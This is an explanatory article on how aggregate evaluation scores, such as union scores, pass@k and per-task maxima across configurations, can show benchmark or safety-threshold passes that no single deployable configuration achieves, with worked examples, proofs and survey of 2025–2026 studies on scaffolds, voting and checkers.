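# Aggregate evaluation scores that report success when no individual configuration succeeds

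## Configurations, scores and the claims drawn from them

In an evaluation, a tester gives an AI model a set of tasks, a grader marks each result right or wrong, and the score is the share marked right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many groups run to compare scores. Companies quote benchmark results when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between products. Safety teams also rely on scores, often by checking whether a model meets a threshold they set before the test.

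An aggregate evaluation score depends on the instructions, settings and software used to run the model, though people tend to read it as a fact about the model alone. Many testers try several such setups and want a single number to report. Some ways of computing that number produce a benchmark win, or a safety pass, that the model did not achieve under any one setup.

### What a tester has to choose

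A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. To get an answer from a checkpoint, the tester also needs a prompt, the text that presents the task and explains how to answer. Sampling settings control how the software picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes. The best known is temperature. At 0, the software picks the most probable word, and higher values make the choice more random. Many recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much intermediate working the model produces before its answer.

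An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by reading files, editing code and running tests. Its configuration also includes a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its steps and turns its outputs into actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats a test of an agent as a test of the scaffold and model together. A configuration may also include safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests.

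A configuration is one full choice of checkpoint, prompt, sampling settings, reasoning effort, scaffold and safeguards. Changing any one of these gives a new configuration, which may score differently. Terminology varies. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses "system" for a model plus its scaffold and counts the effort setting as part of the model, while other groups list effort separately.

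A deployable configuration is one that the tester fixes before seeing the task and that a user could run without knowing the right answer. An example is a specific prompt run at temperature 0 in a specific scaffold. "Whichever of these three prompts gets the question right" is not deployable, because a user would need to know the answer to choose the prompt.

A score table shows the results of several configurations, with one row per configuration and one column per task or test. An aggregate score is any single number computed from several cells of the table. The most common one is the average of a row, which is the score of one configuration. The best single configuration is the one with the highest average when used unchanged on every task.

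The maintainers of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, publish a score table with the verdict on every task for every entry. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembles 134 entries into a table of this kind. Only 61 had a usable model label, so the researchers cleaned up the model names by hand and inferred the scaffolds from the submission names. For more than half the entries, the public record therefore does not properly identify the model or the rest of the configuration.

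### How far the score moves

The choice of aggregate matters little when configurations barely affect scores. The size of their effect depends a good deal on the configuration ingredient, the model and the benchmark.

Take a simple case. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each. The research group Epoch AI looked at four widely used programs for running it and found different prompt wording and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, all under the same benchmark name. When the group tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That is enough to move a model past a competitor. It is also within the reach of luck: Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the settings, and repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much. (A single pass through 198 questions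 at around 77% has a standard error of about three points.)

The effect of changing the configuration needs to be separated from the noise of running the same one again. That noise can also be large for agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score of an unchanged setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

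Epoch AI considers the choice of scaffold the biggest single influence on an agent's test score. It reports that changing only the scaffold shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Liu and colleagues found wider gaps in the public entries from 2023 to 2025. Among models entered with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had nine scaffolds, the gap was 29.8 points. By comparison, the top thirty leaderboard entries span only 8.8 points. However, different teams submitted these entries, and a team that built a better scaffold may also have put more work into everything else. Even repeat entries with the same model and the same named scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

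A controlled comparison gives smaller differences. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 repaired coding tasks, each under the same three scaffolds. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models score 95% or more with every scaffold, so a better scaffold could raise their scores only a little. Inkling, the weakest of the three, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Neither 0.9 nor 29.8 points is a general measure of the scaffold effect.

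On small tests, it can be hard to tell whether the configuration affects the score at all. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent plays a customer-service representative. They tested each model under the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had the largest swing, scoring 0.667 under one scaffold and 0.400 under another, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the tool-calling scaffold with nothing changed, its score went from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks, or half the largest swing. None of the tests between best and worst scaffolds reached statistical significance, so Zhang and colleagues present their figures as estimates only.

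Reasoning effort can change scores a lot, but more effort does not always raise them. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws, GLM-5.1 with feedback on its attempts passed 25.0% of 60 trials at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, it passed 6.7% at low effort, 3.3% at medium and 18.3% at high. Temperature sometimes has no measurable effect. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, compared temperature 0 with the vendors' recommended settings on eleven models and found no significant difference for any of them.

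### The dispute about prompts

The effect of prompt wording is contested. Many earlier papers reported that small changes of wording shift scores dramatically, but Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this variation came from crude scoring. They gave seven models the same questions under 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, without reading a written answer. With that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when a second language model judged whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. Human markers largely agreed with this judge.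 On a mathematics benchmark whose conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, scores were steady under both methods, which suggests that the variation comes from poorly designed scoring rules rather than from rule-based scoring in general.

I̶t is a strong result, and it explains some striking cases.

Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, asked models to choose one of five actions for a planned product or policy change. One fine-tuned model's score rose from 0% to 73% on 11 cases when only the prompt changed, mostly because the worse prompt led it to give answers outside the permitted five. A second result is harder to attribute to scoring. On 50 cases, adding a passage that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging raised the scores of three leading commercial models by 24 to 34 points.

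In Hua and colleagues' data, human markers checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions under all 12 prompts. They reached the same verdict under every prompt for only 52% of the questions. An average score can therefore stay nearly constant while the set of solved tasks changes.

Two scaffolds can also get similar scores by solving different tasks. GLM-5.3's score differed by only 0.9 points, or six of 642 tasks, between two of the scaffolds that Dan and colleagues tried. Yet 15 tasks succeeded only under one scaffold and 21 only under the other. Some of those 36 differences must be due to chance, since each task was attempted only once under each scaffold. Hardy and colleagues tested for the pattern statistically in nearly 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks. They estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model,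 and they conclude that a scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score.

Their analysis also shows that the same results can support a claim about a configuration without supporting one about the underlying model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings of complete model-and-scaffold systems ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across the nine benchmarks, while the reliability of rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

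### Three configurations and ten tasks

In this invented example, a tester runs one checkpoint on ten tasks in three configurations, A, B and C, which differ only in their scaffolds. The bar is 70%, and a 1 marks a success.

| Configuration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
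| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |

Every configuration misses the bar by one task. But every column contains one or two successes, so the union score, the share of tasks that at least one configuration solves, is 100%, while the share that all three solve is 0%. The same thirty cells can correctly be scored as 0%, 60% or 100%, depending on what is being measured.

The example is deliberately extreme. Real configurations overlap much more, at least among the leaders. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all fail the same 51. The choice of aggregate can matter only on the remaining 164 tasks, where the entries differ.

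### Two claims that sound alike

Consider two sentences about the table:

- For every task, some configuration succeeds.
- Some configuration succeeds on every task.

Let S(c, t) = 1 when configuration c solves task t. The per-task claim is that for every task, some configuration solves it (∀t ∃c: S(c, t) = 1). The single-configuration claim is that some configuration solves every task (∃c ∀t: S(c, t) = 1). The two are easy to confuse because they use much the same words in a different order, but the per-task claim lets c depend on t, while the single-configuration claim requires the same c for every task.

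The single-configuration claim implies the per-task claim, since a configuration that solves every task solves each one. The reverse does not hold. In the table, each of the ten tasks has a configuration that solves it, but no configuration solves more than six.

Most headlines claim less than a perfect score, for example that some configuration scores at least 70%. That claim is also false in the table, and the 100% union score doesn't support it because the ten successes come from different rows.

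Only A solves task 4 and only B solves task 7, so a user who has to pick one configuration before seeing any graded answers gets six tasks out of ten whichever one they pick. A rule that chose the right configuration for each task without the answer key would solve more, but somebody would have to build it, and the rule together with A, B and C would be a new configuration with its own score.

### Why a plain average cannot clear the bar

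Not every aggregate is open to this problem. Suppose that m configurations face the same tasks, that there is one criterion of success, and that their scores are s₁, s₂, …, sₘ. Let L be the lowest score and U the highest. Each score is at least L and at most U, so adding up all m of them gives

mL ≤ s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ ≤ mU.

Dividing by m gives

L ≤ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)/m ≤ U.

The equally weighted mean of the configurations' scores lies between the lowest score and the highest, U. If every configuration scores below a threshold b, then U < b, so the mean is also below b. In the table, all three scores are 60%, so the mean is 60%, and rearranging the successes within the rows cannot raise it to 70%.

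The argument also covers unequal weights, provided the tester gives each configuration's whole score a fixed, non-negative weight and the weights sum to 1. The result still cannot exceed U. The proof does not cover cases where some configurations pass and others fail. The mean can then clear the bar while the worst configuration falls far below it, which is serious when safety results differ by scaffold.

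### What can produce a false success

Therefore, if a headline score passes a threshold that every configuration missed, it is not a plain mean of their scores on one criterion over the same tasks. There are five common causes, and they can occur together.

- A maximum for each task. The tester counts a task as solved if any configuration solved it, which turns three scores of 60% into 100%.
- Different configurations for different tests. Split the ten tasks into two tests of five. A solves all of tasks 1 to 5 and B solves all of tasks 6 to 10, so a results page can show two perfect scores, although A gets only one task right on the second test and B only one on the first.
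- Selection from noise. The proof concerns the scores that testers observe, and a lucky run can clear a bar that the configuration would usually miss. With a bar at 0.8, the two identical Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs on τ-bench would have given one fail and one pass. A tester who tries many configurations and reports the best has many chances of such luck.
- Unequal weights inside a row. Suppose that A always repeats its results, and that the tester runs it ten times on each of tasks 1 to 6 but once on each of the others. Then 60 of 64 attempts succeed, or 94%. Uneven weights of this sort also lie behind Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison points one way in every subgroup and the other way after pooling.
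- Averaging over several criteria. Let one configuration score 95% on usefulness and 50% on safety, and another the reverse, with a bar of 70% on each. The mean is 72.5% on both criteria, so the averages pass twice, while each configuration fails one of the two requirements.

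## Counting a task as solved if any configuration solves it

To compute the union score, the tester takes the best result any configuration achieved on each task and averages these results over the tasks. In an invented example, three configurations that each scored 60% had a union score of 100%.

### Why the union score is never the lower one

Let M(t) be the largest entry in column t of the score table, and let T be the number of tasks. Then

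union score = (M(1) + M(2) + … + M(T)) / T.

To find the best single configuration, the tester does the two steps in the opposite order, averaging each row first and then taking the largest average. The order matters. For any configuration c, the result on each task is at most the best result in that column, so S(c, t) ≤ M(t). Adding up over the tasks and dividing by T gives

(S(c, 1) + S(c, 2) + … + S(c, T)) / T ≤ (M(1) + M(2) + … + M(T)) / T.

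The left side is the score of configuration c. Since c could be any configuration, the union score is at least as high as the best configuration's score. The same proof covers graded results, such as how much faster a program runs after an agent has edited it.

The union score exceeds the best configuration's score by the share of tasks that the best configuration fails and some other one solves, so the two scores are equal only when there are no such tasks. Adding a configuration, however bad, never lowers the union score, and raises it if the new configuration solves a task that none of the others solved. A union score over ten configurations is therefore not comparable with one over three.

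Luck alone can raise the combined score above the score of any single configuration. Suppose a configuration always solves 40 of 100 tasks, never solves another 40, and solves each of the remaining 20 half the time. One run solves about 50 tasks. Five runs together solve about 59, because each of the 20 uncertain tasks has a 1 in 32 chance of going unsolved in all five. If a tester labelled the five runs as five configurations, the nine-point difference would look like evidence of complementary skills.

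### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Pass@k measures this effect of repetition for a single configuration. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. If the configuration solves task i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. So

pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

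If a configuration has a 5% chance of solving each task on each attempt, the chance that 64 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.04, so pass@64 is about 96%. Someone who takes the model's first answer still gets a wrong one 19 times out of 20.

How much a score rises between pass@1 and pass@64 depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. If a configuration solves 5% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, pass@1 and pass@64 are both 5%.

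In practice the tester does not know pᵢ. They run n attempts at a task, count x successes, and might be tempted to put the observed rate x/n into the formula. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives too low a figure on average, and proposes an unbiased estimator:

estimated pass@k for one task = 1 − C(n − x, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt failed. Each group has probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ of failing completely, so the expected value of the fraction is also (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

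For example, suppose one of ten attempts succeeds and k is 5. There are 252 possible groups of five, and 126 of them exclude the successful attempt, so the estimate is 50%. Plugging in the observed rate of 10% instead gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The plug-in method amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so it can draw the same failure twice.

When k equals n, the estimator gives 1 for a task with any success and 0 for a task with none. Its average over the tasks therefore equals the union score of the n attempts.

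### How much weight goes to rare successes

Pass@k does not show how reliably a configuration solves each task. To measure this, *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a configuration solves with probability at least τ. Cover@0.8, for instance, counts only the tasks it solves at least 80% of the time.

Their main mathematical result is that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all reliability levels. Writing G(τ) for Cover@τ,

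pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ.

To see why, suppose a task has success probability p. It counts as covered at every level τ from 0 to p. Integrating the weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to p gives 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Averaging over the tasks gives the formula.

When k is 1, all reliability levels have the same weight. As k grows, the weight shifts towards levels near zero. Levels below a value v get a share of 1 − (1 − v)ᵏ, so levels below 5% get about 96% of the weight at k = 64, and levels below 1% get about 92% at k = 256. A high pass@256 therefore gives almost no information about whether the configuration solves a task half the time or one time in fifty.

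Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each task, while model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Pass@10 is 99.9% for A and still 50% for B, which makes A look far better. But Cover@0.8 is 0% for A and 50% for B, and a user who needs dependable answers on a known kind of task would prefer B.

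### Measured gaps

Four sets of results from 2026 give an idea of how large the gap between the union and the best single configuration is in real tests, though they combine different things.

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) provides the clearest evidence for the effect of scaffolds. It compared five leading open-source agents on the 300 software problems of SWE-bench Lite. All five used GPT-4o but differed in their prompts, workflows and tools. The best agent solved 147 problems. Counting a problem as solved if any of the five solved it raises the total to 184, but only 52 problems were solved by all five. GPT-4o is an old model, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

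Hao and colleagues call the 37 extra problems headroom that a better scaffold could recover, which is plausible because the same model did solve them. But a problem counts as solved whether the scaffold made a solution likely or the run succeeded by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeat runs of an unchanged agent on a related benchmark could differ by several points, so some of the 37 may have been solved by chance.

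*LEVI* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image-generation configurations on 1,375 requests with exact requirements, such as the number of dots on each wing of a butterfly-shaped cookie. The best configuration satisfied 807 requests (58.7%), but 1,132 (82.3%) were satisfied by at least one configuration. Only 42 were satisfied by all ten, and 243 by none. Ma and colleagues point out that reaching 82.3% would require choosing a successful configuration separately for each request.

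Most of these ten configurations are models from different companies, so the union does not describe any one model. Much of the gain comes from a few configurations: the best two together pass 962 requests, and the other eight add 170 more. Part of it also depends on the 170 requests, out of 1,132 solved, for which only one of the ten images passes. (The two counts of 170 match by coincidence.) Each configuration produced only one image per request, so we can't tell how many of these passes would happen again.

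Grading errors also tend to inflate a union score, because one false pass is enough to count a task as solved. An AI model judged the LEVI images, and Ma and colleagues did not measure its agreement with people. Suppose a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly passing each bad image, independently of the others. If no configuration can satisfy a request, ten bad images then have an 18% chance of producing at least one false pass. A false failure affects the union much less, because another configuration may still pass the task.

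The LEVI researchers chose the final set of requests after seeing the images, partly based on how easy the requests had proved. Removing requests that every configuration passes widens the gap in percentage points, because the number of extra solved tasks stays the same while the total shrinks.

In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) kept the scaffold fixed and varied the model. Seven models attempted 136 tasks that involve setting up or repairing a software deployment. The best model solved 75.0% of the tasks, while at least one model solved 92.6%, leaving ten unsolved. The researchers also tried another model, Claude Opus 5, on earlier versions of those ten tasks, and it solved four, so which tasks count as unsolved depends on how many models the tester has tried.

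The fourth case uses a stricter criterion than correctness. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied benchmarks that ask agents to make real software run faster. Each task has a reference patch that is known to speed up the program. The researchers replayed these patches on four types of cloud machine and kept 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency on which the patch reliably met the benchmark's own rules. They then examined ten public submissions, all built on the same OpenHands scaffold with different models. At least one submission matched or beat the reference speed on 384 of the 450 tasks.

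Chen and colleagues describe this as an optimistic estimate and say that no single submission need reach the reference on all 384 tasks. They do not give a best single score for the same 450 tasks, but their other figures allow a rough comparison. Among eight submissions scored on the full SWE-fficiency benchmark, the best beat the reference on 259 of 498 tasks. Even if all 259 were among the 411 SWE-fficiency tasks that passed the replay check, that would be 63%, against a union of 354, or 86%. (The 259 leaves out exact ties, which count towards the union.)

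| Results | What varied | Tasks | Best single configuration | Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 5 scaffolds, one model | 300 | 147 (49%) | 184 (61%) | 12 points |
| Ma and colleagues | 10 image configurations | 1,375 | 807 (59%) | 1,132 (82%) | 24 points |
| Ding and colleagues | 7 models, one scaffold | 136 | 102 (75%) | 126 (93%) | 18 points |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 submissions, one scaffold | 450 | not given for these tasks | 384 (85%) | unknown |

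The gaps are large enough that the union would pass many thresholds that no single configuration reaches. With a threshold of 80%, this would happen in both LEVI and FDE-Bench. However, the table does not show how much of each gap reflects real differences between configurations. A fair test would compare the union of ten configurations with the pass@10 of the best one, so that both had the same number of attempts. That comparison is not possible for LEVI and FDE-Bench, which have only one attempt per task and configuration.

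The performance study also shows how a count by task can hide failures. On each of the 66 tasks where no submission reached the reference speed, at least one submission produced a correct patch, so counting by task gives a correctness score of 100%. Of the 660 individual attempts at those tasks, however, 160 failed the checks and three did not finish, so a user running one of these agents would have seen about a quarter of attempts fail.

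Chen and colleagues conclude that there is little room left on these benchmarks to bring more tasks up to the reference speed. This is true of the ten submissions pooled together, but a user runs a single agent, which on the figures above still misses the reference speed on a large share of tasks.

### What a union score can legitimately measure

The union score is still a reasonable statistic. It measures something different from a benchmark ranking, and sometimes that is what matters.

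One legitimate use of the union score is to measure headroom. The gap between it and the best single configuration's score is the most that choosing among the existing results could add. A real selector has to choose without knowing which results are correct, so it will usually add less. If the gap is two points, there is little reason to build a selector.

A developer can also treat the gap as a sign that one configuration could improve. Hao and colleagues made the five-scaffold comparison for this purpose, then built a system in which a strong model reads the records of an agent's successes and failures and rewrites its scaffold. This produces a single scaffold that can be used unchanged on new tasks. On problems from two large projects in SWE-bench Verified, it scored 60.2% and 63.6%, against 59.2% and 61.8% for the best alternative. The average over all 13 test settings, which included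 data science and mathematics, rose from 60.6% to 66.2%. These experiments used a newer model and different tasks, so they do not show how many of the 37 extra problems a better single scaffold could have solved. They suggest that, at least for software work, it is easier to measure the gap than to build a single agent that closes it.

Pass@k can similarly indicate what training might elicit from a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This process has nothing to reinforce on a problem the model never solves, and perhaps not much on one it solves only occasionally. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, considers the case of eight attempts per problem at each training step. If the model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt,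 all eight fail 43% of the time. With a 1% chance, all eight fail 92% of the time.

In Zhou's training runs, the actual gain fell far short of the potential gain. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the untrained model scored 10.2% with one attempt and 69.1% with 256. After standard training, it scored 25.1% with one attempt, which is slightly above the untrained model's score with four attempts and far below 69.1%.

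Finally, a union or a high-k score can serve as an upper estimate of what someone misusing a model could obtain. A person who wants a working cyberattack does not need a reliable model, because they can switch prompts and scaffolds after each failure and stop when something works. If they can recognise a success, the union score is a much closer estimate of what they could obtain than the score of one configuration. An average would understate the danger, so claims about danger need a different aggregate from claims about usefulness.

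The union score is an upper estimate only for the configurations and number of attempts tested. A determined misuser may have a better scaffold or more time, so a low score is somewhat less reassuring about attempts the tester did not think of than about those the tester made. Someone who cannot tell a working recipe from a plausible wrong one will do worse than the union score.

### Does pass@k show the limits of a model's reasoning?

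Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about a stronger reading of pass@k, which holds that pass@k at a large k reveals a model's reasoning boundary, the set of problems it can solve at all. The dispute affects how they judge whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it quicker to use the ones it has.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started the argument by comparing base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As training goes on, pass@1 rises and pass@256 falls. The paper treats average pass@k as the share of problems a model can potentially solve within k attempts, and concludes that training shrinks this share. It also argues that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model.

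One objection to this way of counting is that a model can guess the answer given enough attempts. Any success probability above zero gives a pass@k that approaches 100% as k grows. Dragoi and colleagues found an example in a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The base model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts. A program that ignored the question and picked uniformly at random among the 30 values would score about 3% on one attempt and 89% at pass@64.

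This problem is more serious on some tests than on others. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the same blind guessing would reach only about 23% at pass@256. Guessing is harder still when the solution has to be a working program.

Cover@τ shows more clearly where the base model has an advantage. On probability problems unlike those in training, the base model beat the trained versions at large k. It also did well on Cover@τ at levels below 1%, but its coverage was much lower at 2.5%. Across five kinds of mathematics problem, Dragoi and colleagues found that the base model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time and 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. The best trained version solved 33.6% and 23.3%, respectively.

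These results show that the base model's lead consists of problems it solves very rarely, but not that those rare successes are guesses. A model could find a sound argument once in 200 attempts, and we could not distinguish that from a lucky guess by checking only the final answer.

A variant called CoT-Pass@k is meant to address this by counting an attempt only if the answer is correct and a second model approves the written reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested three such judges on 720 correct solutions and on copies with planted errors. The judges approved 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. When a number in the middle of the reasoning was changed and the answer was left alone, they approved 93%, 98% and 92%. When only the final answer was changed, approval fell to 18%, 34% and 71%. Approval depended mostly on the answer, though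 only weakly for the third judge, which the metric's inventors had used.

The average difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 fell from 19.7 points for an earlier generation of models to 4.1 for a current one. Better reasoning could explain the fall, but the judge misses planted errors, so we can't rely on it to establish that the reasoning is sound.

Taşaltı and colleagues also found evidence that pass@k, like any other score, depends on the configuration and is not a fixed property of the model. On the English AIME problems, they raised the limit on how many tokens, or pieces of text, two models could write. Pass@64, the supposed boundary, rose from 40.0% to 96.7% with the same weights because the models had room to finish.

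Zhou's experiments also weaken the claim that reinforcement learning necessarily shrinks coverage. Standard training lowered pass@256 on Omni-MATH only from 69.1% to 68.3%, on average over three runs, while pass@1 more than doubled. A modified method, which kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems where the base model had failed all eight attempts, raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%.

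Zhou attributes the losses under standard training to problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but can often solve within 256 attempts. This fits the calculation about groups of eight, since eight attempts at such a problem often include no correct one to learn from. The size of the effect is uncertain because Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems in this category but only 201 across all categories.

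*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from three families, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. Its method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of what the base model solves, adds teacher guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Because the teacher introduces reasoning patterns from outside, the result does not contradict the 2025 finding about reinforcement learning on its own. It does show that further training can exceed the base model's pass@256.

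## When a combination of configurations is a working system

In the invented table of ten tasks, A, B and C each score 60%, and reaching their union score of 100% requires the answer key. A user needs a selector, a rule that picks one answer or one configuration per task without the key. A system with a selector can score higher than any of its member configurations.

The union score is still a ceiling for any system that always returns one of its members' answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that such a system must fail wherever all its members fail. A system that writes a new answer from its members' drafts can exceed this limit. How close a selector gets to the ceiling depends on what information it has. A checker tests finished answers, a vote compares them with each other, and a router uses only the task description.

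### Checkers

In software, the usual checker is a set of unit tests, which run code and compare its output with the expected output. Suppose a user has a perfect checker for the ten tasks. They run A on all ten, the checker rejects its answers to tasks 7 to 10, and they run B on those four. All ten tasks succeed after 14 runs.

Now suppose the checker wrongly accepts a quarter of bad answers. On average, it accepts one of A's four failures, and the system scores 90%. If the checker accepts everything, the system scores 60%, the same as A alone. Wrong rejections can also lower the score. If the checker rejects A's correct answer to task 4, the user moves on to B and C, which both fail it.

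The tests must also be ones a user could have. A benchmark's hidden tests are its answer key, so an agent that keeps trying until it passes them only reproduces the union score. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin point out in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) that a user without a checker to recognise the good attempt has to fall back on a vote.

In *The Capability Frontier: Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks and compared each benchmark's top model with a perfect selector at the same cost. Choosing the best model for each question cut errors by 54% on average. When the selector also chose among several finished answers, errors fell by 82%, the figure in the subtitle. This larger reduction depends on assuming a judge that makes no mistakes and costs nothing. Fowler and colleagues state this assumption clearly,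 but they also describe the gains as achievable today, which their calculation cannot establish.

Real checkers recover much less than the full gap between the best single model and the union. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026), a verifier read eight small models' answers to science questions from ARC-Challenge. It scored 89.3%, compared with 87.3% for the best single model and 97.0% for the union, and it fell short on the other benchmarks.

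Chen measured how a cascade performs as its checker gets worse. A cascade runs a cheap model first and passes the question to an expensive one if the checker rates the answer as unreliable. Chen's checker measured how well five answers from the cheap model, GPT-5-nano, agreed, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones about 90% of the time. At the same total cost, the cascade beat a random split of questions between the two models by 12.1 points. When Chen added noise until the checker was barely better than chance, the advantage shrank to 1.2 points.

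### Majority votes

Voting requires several answers that can be compared, but it doesn't require tests. The user runs every configuration, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and returns the answer from the largest group.

In the example, two of the three configurations are right on every task except 4 and 7. If right answers always match, the majority vote gets the other eight tasks right and scores 80%, passing the 70% bar that A, B and C each miss. This pass is legitimate because a user who runs all three and takes the majority answer gets the same result. On tasks 4 and 7, only one configuration is right. The 80% score counts both tasks as failures, although if the two wrong answers differ, picking one of the three answers at random would be right a third of the time.

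Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, but two correct repairs of the same bug may share hardly any code, so a vote on programs needs another way to group them. For free-form answers, *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) therefore treats its main score as a diagnostic, not as a vote that anyone could deploy. The score counts a question as won if more than half of the models are correct, which can't be determined without the answer key. A vote computed from a table of correct and incorrect marks only estimates how a vote on the actual answers would do.

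The same paper gives a formula for the gain from three voters. Let B be the best member's score, D the share of tasks that two members both fail, averaged over the three pairs, and F the share that all three fail. The vote loses a task when at least two members fail it. Adding up the pairs gives 3D, but this counts a task that all three fail three times instead of once, so the share of lost tasks is 3D − 2F. The vote's gain over the best member is therefore

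gain = 1 − B − 3D + 2F.

In the example, A and B never fail together, A and C both fail task 7, and B and C both fail task 4. So 3D is 0.2, F is 0, and the gain is 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

### How shared errors remove the gain

Even when every configuration scores 60%, the gain depends on which tasks each one fails. Suppose instead that all three configurations fail the same four tasks. Then D and F are both 0.4, the gain is zero, and the user gets the same score from three runs as from one. If the twelve failures are spread over six tasks, two per task, the vote scores 40%, which is worse than any member. The most favourable arrangement gives 90%.

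If each voter is right with probability p and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.6 this is 64.8%, a gain of only about five points. The 80% in the example depends on the voters' failures overlapping less often than independent failures would.

Real models tend to make the same errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested a vote of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on trading calls. Independent errors would have given an accuracy of 64.9%, but the vote reached only 59.9%. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96. A common formula for the effective number of independent voters is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of voters and ρ the correlation. Here it gives 1.03, so the three models were equivalent to about one independent voter.

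Even at a weak correlation of 0.1, the formula makes a thousand voters equivalent to about ten independent ones, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out. This figure describes how much the vote's result fluctuates and does not mean that the vote has to be wrong. However, adding voters cannot fix cases in which their shared influences leave each voter with less than a 50% chance of being right. *Odds Law* proves that, as voters are added, the error rate of a vote between right and wrong approaches the share of such cases.

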